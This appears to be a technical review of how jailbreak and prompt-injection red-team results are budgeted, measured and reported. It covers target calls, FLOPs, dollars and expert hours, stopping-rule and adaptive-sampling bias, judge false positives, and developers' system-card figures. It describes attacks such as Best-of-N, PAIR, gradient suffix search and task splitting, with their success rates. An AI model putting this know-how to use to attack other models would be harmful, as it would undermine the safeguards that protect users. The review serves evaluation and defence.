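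The ranking of the same two models also reverses between attacks. Within ten steps, gradient search succeeded on 67% of the goals against the safety-trained version and 36% against the ordinary one. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which used attacks written in natural language and may not have prepared the model for strings of odd tokens.

The choice of unit can change both the measured budget of an attack and which attack is best. When the budget is counted in target calls, Best-of-N does best with a new variant of the prompt for every response. But processing a new prompt takes computation, and the target model can reuse that work if it generates several responses to the same prompt. For one fitted model, Biroli calculates that if processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating a response, the search that uses the least computation generates about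 four responses per variant. If processing takes four times as much, the best number is about nine.

### Preparation that no run-time count includes

An attack can take little compute to run because someone else did the compute-heavy part earlier. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) had already measured the attacker's budget in total FLOPs when they pointed out, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table would count as zero FLOPs. They argue that such jailbreaks have limited value because developers are likely to block them in newer models.

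The problem also affects less trivial attacks. The strongest attack in their comparison, a random search over suffixes, averaged 89% across ten models, but it started from a prepared template and suffix. They acknowledge that this preparation hides how much computation the attack really takes. Counting target calls also leaves out preparation. He and colleagues tested a set of eight hand-written templates that averaged 90.7% across the five targets with at most eight calls per goal and no attacking model, but the count excludes the time people spent writing the templates.

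This may help explain why studies disagree about which attacks use computation best. Boreiko and colleagues found that optimisation-based attacks significantly outperformed those driven by a language model. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack by FLOPs and found that prompting methods tended to be more efficient than optimisation. The studies also addressed somewhat different questions. An attack that uses more computation can have the higher final success rate, while one that uses less gains more per operation early on.

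### Whether computation should replace target calls

He and colleagues object to using FLOPs as the main measure of budget for two reasons. Developers of closed models generally do not publish the numbers needed to calculate FLOPs, so a tester can only guess how much computation a call to GPT-5 or Gemini uses. A single total also combines resources that an attacker cannot exchange for one another. Two attacks may use equal computation while one sends the target 100 suspicious requests and the other sends two.

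Ehghaghi and colleagues argue instead for measuring the budget in FLOPs, because the number of operations, unlike time and energy, doesn't depend on the hardware or on how efficiently the software uses it. FLOPs also put gradient calculations, calls to an attacking model and calls to the target on one scale. They add that a conversion factor turns FLOPs into energy, computing time or dollars, so a ranking by FLOPs also holds in those units.

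That last step works only if the same factor applies to every part of the attack. Suppose attack A uses 10 units of computation on the target, while attack B uses 2 on the target and 20 on the attacker's own machine. A uses fewer FLOPs, with 10 units to B's 22. But if the attacker pays five times as much per unit for computation on the target, A costs 50 and B costs 30, so the ranking reverses.

The better unit therefore depends on how the attacker reaches the target. Someone who downloads an open model has no account to lose and can make as many calls as their hardware allows, so computation is the real limit. It is also easy to estimate because the parameter count is public. For a closed model, the number of calls to the target describes the limit better, and a tester can report the computation spent on other models alongside that number.

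Transferred attacks show why target calls and total computation are both useful measures. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which they treated as closed. Within ten steps, the suffixes succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench goals. All the optimisation took place on the small model, where a provider could not have observed it. A count of target calls would therefore omit nearly all of the work. Total computation would include it but would not show how little of the attack the provider could see.

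### Dollars

A dollar budget counts the work of different models in one unit. *The Trojan Example* (2025) calculates the cost of an attack on GPT-4o using prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each round costs about $0.0037, and five rounds plus a small starting cost come to about $0.0185. The target accounts for 97% of each round's cost, so a dollar budget for this attack is almost the same as a budget of target calls.

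The paper reports less than 2 cents per jailbreak, but that figure is the price of five rounds on one goal, whether or not they succeed. If every goal used all five rounds and 80% succeeded, each success would cost about 2.3 cents, though stopping early would lower that cost.

Dollar estimates also change when providers change their prices. Timm and colleagues' figures of about $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak would halve if the price of an attempt halved, even if neither model's safeguards changed. At these prices, money would hardly deter anyone with a serious purpose. Such attackers are more likely to be limited by the risk of losing access or the lack of someone who can design a working attack.

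### Expert hours

For attacks that people develop by hand, the scarce resource is skilled time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so recording only success or failure would rate them all equally, but its experts needed more time for some systems than for others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart.

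In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says the time increased from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The time also varied within a single model, from about 5 hours for biological misuse to about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An average over all types of harm would hide that difference.

Search times depend partly on luck, since a team may happen to find a weakness early or late. Suppose each time came from a single discovery, and the chance of finding a jailbreak in the next minute stayed constant during each search. If the two models were equally robust, the second time would be at least 42 times the first in only about 2% of cases. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but the true factor could be well above or below 40.

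The number of hours needed also depends on who is searching. AISI's specialists may need much less time than a typical attacker. Their methods may also have improved between the two tests, in which case difficulty increased more than the time did. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, other attackers need hardly any expert time until the developer blocks it.

### Reducing the curve to one number

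Whatever the unit, the full result is a curve of how many goals the attack reaches at each budget. Developers and customers often want a single number instead. Statistical models reduce the curve to a few fitted parameters, while other summaries directly combine success with the budget spent.

One of these is the average number of target calls per goal, which He and colleagues report. A goal that succeeds counts the calls up to its first success, and a goal that never succeeds counts the whole cap B. The average equals

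1 + (1 − ASR@1) + (1 − ASR@2) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1))

because the tester makes the next call only on goals that have not yet succeeded. It is therefore the area above the success curve. Curves with different shapes can have the same area, so the average cannot show whether an attack succeeds early on a few goals or later on many.

Calls per success is this average divided by the success rate. In the HarmBench tests, Best-of-N needed about 118 target calls per success against GPT-4o and 86 against gpt-oss-120b, while PAIR needed 37 and 258. The attack that needs fewer calls still differs between the two models, but the measure now depends on the cap, because every failed goal adds the full B calls to the total.

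Suppose half the goals on target A always succeed and the rest never do, while every goal on target B has a 10% chance of success on each call.

| Cap | Success on A | Success on B | Calls per success on A | Calls per success on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 65% | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 50% | nearly 100% | 101 | 10 |

With a cap of one, A appears to take one-fifth as many calls to attack as the other target. With a cap of 100, it appears to take ten times as many, although the target has not changed. The extra calls all go to goals the attacker can't achieve, and a sensible attacker would give up on them. At a cap of 10, the two targets look almost the same even though their curves are very different.

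*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses cost per success to measure a defence that trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before it replies. The cost with the defence, divided by the cost without it, ranges from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks. The ratio of 122 is based on two successes in 120 goals with the defence, compared with 104 without it. One fewer success with the defence would have raised the ratio to about 240, and one more would have lowered it to about 80.

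Miah and colleagues also count turns for some attacks and separate attempts or search iterations for others. The unit cancels when they divide two counts for the same attack, so each ratio is meaningful by itself. But doubling the turns may not take the same extra effort as doubling the iterations, so a larger ratio for one attack does not show that the defence hinders that attack more.

Compute to 50% risk excludes failures beyond the halfway point, but it also discards the rest of the curve. On a version of Tulu 3 trained on example conversations, neither PAIR nor gradient search reached half the goals, so both were assigned infinity. Yet PAIR succeeded on 42% of goals and gradient search on 31%, and PAIR gained about seven times as much success per unit of computation. For a harm where a single success would be serious, the computation needed to reach the first few per cent of goals may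 matter more than the computation needed to reach half.

The cost-aware success rate in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, published in October 2026, gives less credit for late successes. If K is the number of target calls after the first and N is the largest number allowed, each successful goal scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

and each failure scores 0. A success on the first call is therefore worth 1 and a success on the last permitted call is worth 0.8. The penalty of 0.2 is a choice, and it limits how much cost can matter. An attack that always succeeds on its last call scores 80%, ahead of one that succeeds on 79% of the goals at the first call.

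Dividing by N also removes much of the difference between large and small budgets. A success after 25 extra calls loses only 0.002 when N = 250, while a success after 10 extra calls loses 0.05 when N = 20. Raising the cap therefore reduces the penalty for the same success, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to account for the attacker's effort.

The published results lose even more information, because the cost-aware success rates for PAIR don't show how early it succeeded. Its ordinary success rates on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its cost-aware rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each cost-aware rate is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate, so every success received the full penalty. The paper explains that PAIR ran through all 20 iterations in these experiments.

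## Errors from stopping at success and from adaptive choice

Red-team reports often give more detailed figures alongside the overall success rate, such as a rate for each attack or the chance that a single attempt works. Testers calculate these figures from the records of a search that stopped at the first success, skipped goals that an earlier attack had reached, and gave promising attacks more attempts. Simple averages of these records can therefore be badly wrong even when ASR@B is right. Judge errors are more damaging because they also distort ASR@B.

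| Source of error | Effect on per-attempt and per-attack figures | Effect on ASR@B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first success | Too high when averaged goal by goal | None |
| Running later attacks only on unreached goals | Usually too low for later attacks | None in the same test |
| Giving more attempts to attacks that do well | Usually too low for any given attack | None, for an attacker with the same policy |
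| Reporting the best of many attacks | Too high | Too high if the same goals served to choose the attacks |
| Judge false positives | Too high | Too high, increasingly so as B grows |

### Stopping at the first success

Suppose a tester repeats one attack on a goal until it works, then estimates the per-attempt success probability p as one divided by the number of attempts. A success on the fourth attempt gives an estimate of 25%. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that this estimate is too high on average. If N is the number of attempts up to the first success, the average of 1/N is

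−p ln p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.10 this is 0.26, more than two and a half times the true value. One run in ten succeeds on the first attempt and produces an estimate of 100%. Those runs alone contribute 0.10 to the average, and the longer runs add to it. The relative error is larger for harder goals. At p = 0.01 the average estimate is 0.047, almost five times too high.

Dividing all successes by all attempts largely avoids this error if every goal has the same p, but not if goals differ. Suppose half the goals have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, for an average of 30%, and the cap is five attempts. Averaging 1/N over the goals, counting each unreached goal as zero, gives about 45%. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives about 23%, because hard goals use more attempts and so count for more. The success rate on first attempts alone averages the correct 30%, because stopping can't affect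 them.

A tester who wants to use more than the first attempt can continue until reaching a fixed number of successes. Haldane's *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) explains why a fixed sample size is awkward when p is unknown. Counting 1,000 blood cells would give 20 ± 1.3% for a common type, needlessly precise for many purposes, but 1 ± 0.31% for a rare type, which does not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. Counting until a set number of successes makes the relative precision about the same for common and rare events.

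The plain ratio of successes to attempts is still slightly too high under this rule. If the m-th success comes on attempt n, the unbiased estimate, as Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved, is

(m − 1) / (n − 1)

If the fifth success comes on the 41st attempt, this estimator gives 4/40, or 10%, while the plain ratio of successes to attempts gives 12%. Haldane's approximate variance formula puts the standard error at about 5 percentage points. The estimator requires at least two successes. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) describes it as the unbiased estimator with the smallest variance. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2010) states that, with three or more successes and under certain conditions, it can also guarantee at a chosen confidence level that the true probability lies within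 a chosen factor of the estimate, whatever that probability is.

For a hard goal with p = 0.01, five successes take 500 attempts on average, so the method suits a few important goals better than a whole benchmark. Making the same number of attempts on every goal without stopping early, as Feng and colleagues did for their forecasts, also gives an unbiased average.

### Goals the test never reaches

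A tester who caps the number of attempts per goal will finish many goals without a success. Leaving those goals out of the average number of attempts can make very different targets look alike. With a cap of five, successes take 2.8 attempts on average if each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.10, and 3.0 if p = 0.01. The tenfold difference in p shows up almost entirely in the share of goals reached, which falls from 41% to 5%.

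Statisticians treat an unreached goal as a *censored* observation. The tester knows that the first success would have come after attempt B, but not when. A goal that succeeds on attempt N contributes p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the likelihood of the data, and an unreached goal contributes (1 − p)^B. If all goals share the same p, the value of p that maximizes the likelihood is total successes divided by total attempts, counting all B attempts for each unreached goal. For 100 goals this gives about 41/410 in the first case and 5/490 in the second, close to the true values. If goals differ in difficulty, the tester needs to model how p varies between them, for example with a Beta distribution.

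In extreme cases of this problem, an aligned model may produce an unsafe response to a given prompt only once in a million samples, so a budget of ten samples will almost never include one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) therefore gives a lower bound on how many samples it is likely to take to get the first unsafe response.

Censoring is harder to handle when some goals get fewer attempts than others, perhaps because money ran out. *Helpful to a Fault* uses tools from medical survival analysis, including the *hazard*, the chance that a strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies together the share of goals that failed at each step, counting only the goals tried at that step.

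Suppose 20 of 100 goals succeed on the first attempt. The tester then has to drop 40 of the remaining 80, and 10 of the 40 that were kept succeed on the second attempt. Counting successes over all 100 goals gives 30%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%, which is what the test should have found on average if every goal had been given up to two attempts. This holds only if the dropped goals were no harder or easier than the 40 that were kept. If a provider closed the account while the tester was working on the hardest goals, 40% would be too high.

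### Later attacks get the leftover goals

Stopping at the first success also distorts comparisons between attacks. Suppose a test has ten goals, attack A works on goals 1 to 5, and attack B works on goals 1 to 4 and 6. If A runs first, B runs only on goals 6 to 10 and succeeds on one of them, a rate of 20%. If B runs first, it runs on all ten goals and succeeds on five, a rate of 50%, while A's rate falls from 50% to 20%. ASR@2 is 60% in both orders.

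The 20% is B's success rate on goals where A has failed, which is useful for deciding what to run after A. It is misleading as a measure of B's strength, and the error can carry over to the next test. With the starting values that *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses for Thompson sampling, B's expected success rate is 50% if its past rate was 50%, but 29% if its past rate was 20%. With the lower estimate, B will tend to run late again and have another low success rate on leftover goals.

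The consequences are worse if the developer blocks A. Suppose a third attack, C, reached three of the ten goals when run alone. A tester limited to one attempt who trusts the records would choose C over B and measure a success rate of 30%, although B would have reached 50%. The scheduling study initially avoided this problem by measuring each attack in advance on separate goals. Its updates during the test can still underrate late attacks, because they give those attacks' failures on hard goals full weight.

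The same effect occurs between the turns of a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) measures how often a model that first answers a self-treatment request safely gives unsafe guidance in one of the next two turns. The rate covers only conversations with a safe first answer, so its denominator differs between models, and the study reports it alongside the rate. When a model often fails on the first answer, only its safest conversations count toward the later rate. If model X fails on the first answer to 50 of 100 requests and later on 5 of the other 50, its later rate is 10%. If model Y fails on the first answer to 10 of the 100 and later on 18 of the other 90, its later rate is 20%, although it fails on 28 requests in total and X fails on 55.

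Later attempts can also look useless because the goals left over are harder. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco reports that successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement, and concludes that further rounds gain the attacker little. That is fair for this set of goals, but it doesn't show that refinement stops working, since successes also become rarer under plain repetition once the easy goals are gone. If one goal in ten had a 70% chance of success in every round and the rest had none, 91% of the eventual successes would come in the first two rounds, even though the chance of success on each goal stayed the same.

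The most direct remedy is to run every attack on the same random sample of goals without stopping at the first success. With 30 attacks and 20 goals, this takes 600 attempts, while a whole test of 100 goals capped at five attempts each takes at most 500. An option that needs fewer attempts is to draw a new random order of attacks for each goal and compare attacks only on the goals where they ran first. But with 30 attacks and 100 goals, each attack would run first about three times, which is far too few for a ranking.

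Comparing attacks within each goal also removes differences in difficulty. *Helpful to a Fault* does this for attack language with a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the hazard. Each goal has its own baseline hazard, so an attack language does not look strong merely because its successes came on easy goals.

### Attacks that earn more attempts

A learning policy introduces a further error because it gives more attempts to attacks that have done well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under many such policies each option's average result is biased downward. Their proof requires that better results for an option never make the policy less likely to choose it, other things being equal, and that when the policy doesn't choose an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it chooses. Common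 bandit policies, including Thompson sampling, meet both conditions in standard settings.

Their smallest example has two options and three attempts. The tester tries attacks A and B once each, then gives the third attempt to the one that did better, or to A if they tie. Suppose both have a true success rate of 40%. B gets a second attempt only if it succeeded and A failed, and that attempt lowers B's average from 100% to an expected 70%. If B's first attempt failed, it gets no second attempt and its average stays at 0%. Over many repetitions, B's measured success rate averages 32.8% and A's averages 35.2%, so both attacks look weaker than they are.

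In simulations with rewards whose standard deviation was 1, three policies produced averages that were 0.25 to 0.37 too low after 8 to 40 attempts. The bias almost disappeared in long runs for a policy that kept exploring at random. For a policy that always chose the option that looked best so far, the bias was still about 0.2 after 1,000 attempts, because that policy never went back to good options that had given low rewards early on by chance. Red-team tests with a few attempts per attack are more like the short runs.

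Shin and colleagues showed that this is only one of three effects. Favouring successful attacks during the search pushes their averages down. Stopping when results look good pushes them up, and so does choosing an attack to report because it did well. For any one attack, the bias equals

−Cov(average result, number of attempts) / expected number of attempts

The covariance is positive if the attack tends to get more attempts when its average is high, and the bias is then negative. Stopping at the first success makes the covariance negative and the bias positive, because a high average then occurs with few attempts. For p = 0.10, the covariance is −1.56 and the expected number of attempts is 10, so the bias is +0.156, which accounts for the gap between 0.10 and 0.26.

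When all three effects are present, the net bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues proved that it is positive for lil'UCB, an upper-confidence-bound policy that stops once one option has received far more attempts than the rest and then reports that option. They left open whether the bias is also positive for other policies for finding the best option. A tester therefore can't assume that the reported success rate of the attack that a learning policy tried most is an underestimate.

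### Correcting adaptive records

*Inverse-probability weighting* divides each result by the probability that the policy would choose that attack at that moment. Results from attacks that the policy rarely chose then count for more. Over n choices, the estimate for an attack is

(1/n) × the sum of (result / probability of choosing the attack), over the times the policy chose it

The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. If a policy has a 5% chance of choosing an attack on each of 100 goals, it will use the attack about five times, and each success will add 20 percentage points to the estimate. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, weighting raised the mean squared error to 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average.

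The tester also has to record the probabilities during the test, and none of them can be zero. Weighting can't correct for a rule such as UCB1, which chooses deterministically from the results so far and so gives every attack a probability of 0 or 1. It can't correct for a fixed attack order either, because in the example with ten goals, B had no chance of running on the goals that A had reached.

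Nie and colleagues also tried making two attempts at each choice, one to guide the policy and one for the estimate. This removed the bias, but the mean squared error in short runs was 1% to 35% higher than for the plain average because the estimate used only half the data. A more complex method, which models how the policy made its choices, left at most 18% of the bias and reduced the error in every short run. It requires the tester to know the policy exactly and to add random noise to its decisions.

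An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so testers who stop when the results look convincing need a different kind of interval. If two attacks are equally effective and a tester checks for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every attempt, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so the tester can stop at any time.

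A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval. After 100 attempts, one standard construction gives about ±15 percentage points, compared with ±10 for an ordinary interval at a success rate of 50%. If it must cover 30 attacks at once, so that it stays valid for whichever attack the tester later singles out, the width grows to about ±20 points after 100 attempts with each. A confidence sequence prevents the tester from claiming more certainty than the data support, but it doesn't remove the bias from the average.

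### The best of many attacks

As in the test with 500 attempts, the highest observed success rate is usually inflated by luck, even if every attack gets the same number of attempts. A larger test shrinks this error but does not remove it. If 30 attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, each is tried once on each of 100 goals, and the results are independent, the highest observed rate will typically be about 28%, two standard errors too high.

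This is consistent with the finding that adaptive averages are too low. Nie and colleagues explain that the leading option in any one test has probably been lucky, but a different option may lead in the next. Over many tests, each option can average below its true rate even though the winner of each test looks better than it is.

The error affects ASR@B if the tester uses the same goals to choose the attacks and to calculate the score. A library of 30 attacks contains so many possible sets of five that part of the best set's score on 100 goals will usually be due to chance. A tester can avoid this by using 50 goals to choose the attacks and another 50 to measure their success. For a single attack with a true success rate of 20%, the measurement on the second 50 goals has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but the choice of attacks does not bias it.

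Repeating the attack on the old goals is a weaker check than trying it on new ones. It removes the luck of individual responses, but the attack may still suit those goals unusually well. FAR.AI's staged filter used new goals in its second stage, but its final count covered all the goals in a domain, including those from the earlier stages.

### Judge errors accumulate

For a single response, the expected measured success rate is

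(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

where α is the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It makes different kinds of error on the two models, however, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack.

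Repeated attempts magnify these differences, because independent false positives accumulate by the same formula as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that on a goal the attack can never achieve, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate has a 39.5% chance of reporting a false success over 50 attempts. Over 100 attempts, the chance is 63%, compared with 18% for a judge with a 0.2% false-positive rate. On such goals, two equally robust models could therefore score 45 points apart because the judge makes more mistakes on one of them. With one attempt per goal, the gap would be less than a point. If an attack can truly reach 40% of the goals, a 1% false-positive rate would raise the measured ASR@100 to about 78%.

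Missed successes matter less as the budget grows, at least for goals that the attack reaches repeatedly. If 5% of attempts succeed and the judge misses a quarter of the successes at random, it will recognise at least one success in 100 attempts about 98% of the time. A judge that also counts some failures as successes can therefore make the target look too robust in a short test and not robust enough in a long one.

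The calculation changes if the judge's errors are correlated. Suppose the judge is wrong half the time on 2% of the goals, perhaps because harmless answers to those requests look harmful, and never wrong on the others. Its average false-positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only about 2% of the goals will show a false success. The share of goals with a false success could therefore be 63% or much lower, and a tester needs to check the judge on the complete procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, to measure it.

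### Judging the successes again

Judging every flagged response a second time adds little work because most attempts fail and aren't flagged. Suppose the first judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes and a second judge accepts 5% of those mistakes. The combined error rate is 0.05% per attempt, which lowers the chance of a false success over 100 attempts from 63% to about 5%. If the second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first and accepts half of them, the chance is still 39%.

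Automated judges often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks. Another judge had already flagged all 6,642 labelled responses as harmful, but the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. On a balanced sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, three of the four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time. The accuracy of these three fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

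The study estimates a corrected success rate by multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because precision applies to a single response, and a goal may have several flagged ones. At 22% precision, a goal with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, but a goal with five has a 71% chance if the judge's errors are independent. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

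Franco's tests show that a second judgment can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. A fast scorer guided the attacks, then a panel of five models re-judged every apparent success and confirmed those that received at least four votes. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged results, depending on the attack and the target. The confirmation rates for Opus 4.8 imply that the fast scorer flagged about 49% of PAIR's results and 16% of TAP's. After the panel's review, the success rates were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP, so PAIR's large lead disappeared.

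PAIR allowed up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel searches, which gave the scorer many chances to err. That fits the pattern of accumulating errors, although Franco did not test this explanation. The scorer's verdicts also determined when PAIR stopped, so a false success could end a search that might have found a real one later. Re-judging afterwards removes the false success but can't restore the lost attempts, so the confirmed rate may be too low. A tester can avoid this by running the second judgment during the search and continuing whenever a response fails it.

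Re-judging only the flagged responses also fails to find the successful attacks that the first judge missed. To estimate how many there are, people would have to label a random sample of the responses that the judge marked as failures, separately for each target and attack.

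## How budgets are reported and what a robustness claim should state

Readers can allow for a short budget, a weak attack order or a lenient judge only if the tester publishes the details. Developers mostly publish these details in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its safety tests. A card may report a test result as a single percentage or as rates for several numbers of attempts and more than one attacker.

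### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the number of attempts for each of its main prompt injection tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November. The table shows results without the extra safeguards against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to its products. Shade is the automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan.

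| Test | Where the attacks came from | Attempts | Success against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Public competitions, keeping attacks that worked on many models | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Coding, first attacker | Shade, trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Shade, after longer and more varied training | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
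| Computer use | Shade, optimised on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |

Someone who quoted only one of these results could report that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time or in 95% of scenarios. The tests also cover different tasks, so the budget explains only part of the difference.

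Success rates per attempt and per scenario can lead to different conclusions, even within one test. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic also added probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions. The probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. They would therefore help a great deal against an attacker limited to one or two tries but very little against one with 200. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 twice, in two different scenarios, and against Claude Opus 5 five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, although Anthropic rightly treats a difference this small as noise.

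Changing the attacker reversed a much larger difference between the two models. The first coding attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger one succeeded on 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Both attackers had 200 attempts on each of the same 40 scenarios, so a reader who knew only the budget could not have predicted which model would have the lower attack success rate.

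Much of the Fable 5.1 result comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers any request that a filter flags as a possible cyberattack. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. In the second, it handled about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks were against it. The combined system is the right one to test for someone using the product, but the result is weak evidence about how well Fable 5.1 itself resists prompt injection.

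The card reports budgets less uniformly for jailbreak tests. Anthropic's own automated attacker had 400 calls per run, could see when a filter blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. A second company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts, but the card doesn't say how many hours it spent. Gray Swan's attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 queries, but the description of that test gives no cap on attempts per query. The cap matters because a 1% success rate after 500 attempts per query would be much stronger evidence of robustness than the same rate after five.

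Averaging over repeated runs can also hide how many prompts succeed at least once. To test whether Claude would assist with malicious coding, Anthropic ran each of 61 harmful prompts 10 times and reports a refusal rate of 90.3%, which implies about 59 failures to refuse in 610 runs. Those failures could have come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59, so the share of prompts that succeed within ten tries could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. Anthropic must have the records to calculate it.

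OpenAI's comparison of two models has a similar uncertainty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose every response other than a refusal is a success and an attacker can repeat each request ten times independently. The attacker's success rate against Astra after ten attempts could then range from 8.5%, if the same requests always succeed, to 59%, if all requests are equally hard. For Sol, the range is 41% to 99.5%. With such a large gap in refusal rates, it seems unlikely that Astra would have the higher success rate after ten attempts, but this is still possible given only the two reported percentages.

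The choice of goals also affects the attack success rate. For its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed the goals on which all its models had been consistently safe, because the original set had become too easy to distinguish them. Removing such goals makes the test more sensitive but raises the rate. If six attacks succeed on a set of 100 goals and the developer drops 60 that never succeed, the rate rises from 6% to 15%. The same card covers "known prompt injection attacks", so its prompt injection result is evidence about familiar attacks, not new ones.

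Results also vary with the route an attack takes. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when injections came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while on a graphical desktop 17.8% succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

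Government institutes have used other measures. The UK's AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has recommended looking at repeated attempts. An institute's figure in hours can't be converted to a developer's figure in calls unless someone also records how many calls the experts made. Trajectory Labs recorded both hours and requests, which shows that doing so is practical.

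### What a robustness claim should contain

Eight items would let a reader work out which attacker a result describes and how far to trust it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Threat model | What counts as success, where the goals came from, which system answered, and what the attacker knew and could access |
| Budget and unit | The cap, what it counts, whether it applies to each goal or the whole test, and the work done beforehand |
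| Success curve | The rate at every budget up to the cap, with its sampling error |
| Search policy | How the tester chose the next attack, and what data the attack order came from |
| Stopping rule | When the tester gave up on a goal, and when the whole test ended |
| Spread over orders | The highest and lowest rates over several orders of attacks and goals |
| Judge error | False positives and missed successes, for each target and type of attack |
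| Upper bound | If no attack succeeded, the highest success rate the test cannot rule out |

The first and seventh items overlap with recommendations by Chouldechova and colleagues. They reviewed the literature and found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

Evaluators need to define success in the threat model before anyone reads the responses. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's policy allowed one of them. In the other ten, the testers split a task into innocuous-looking requests, and in four of those sessions they got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. The number of successes is therefore zero if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone, and four if it is enough that an attacker who used Fable 5.1 finished with one. Anthropic argues that weaker models would probably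 have managed comparable results unaided. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about how much Fable 5.1 contributed, and a report should state it separately from the count.

Public disputes about jailbreaks can depend on the same point. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

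The description of the target should include its settings. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the model reason before answering. The stronger coding attacker had a success rate of 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking and 40.30% without, so a wrong label could roughly double or halve a result.

Reporting a few well-spaced points on the success curve is far better than reporting one. The Decoder reports Gray Swan's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. He et al. go further and publish the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 calls, which requires no additional calls.

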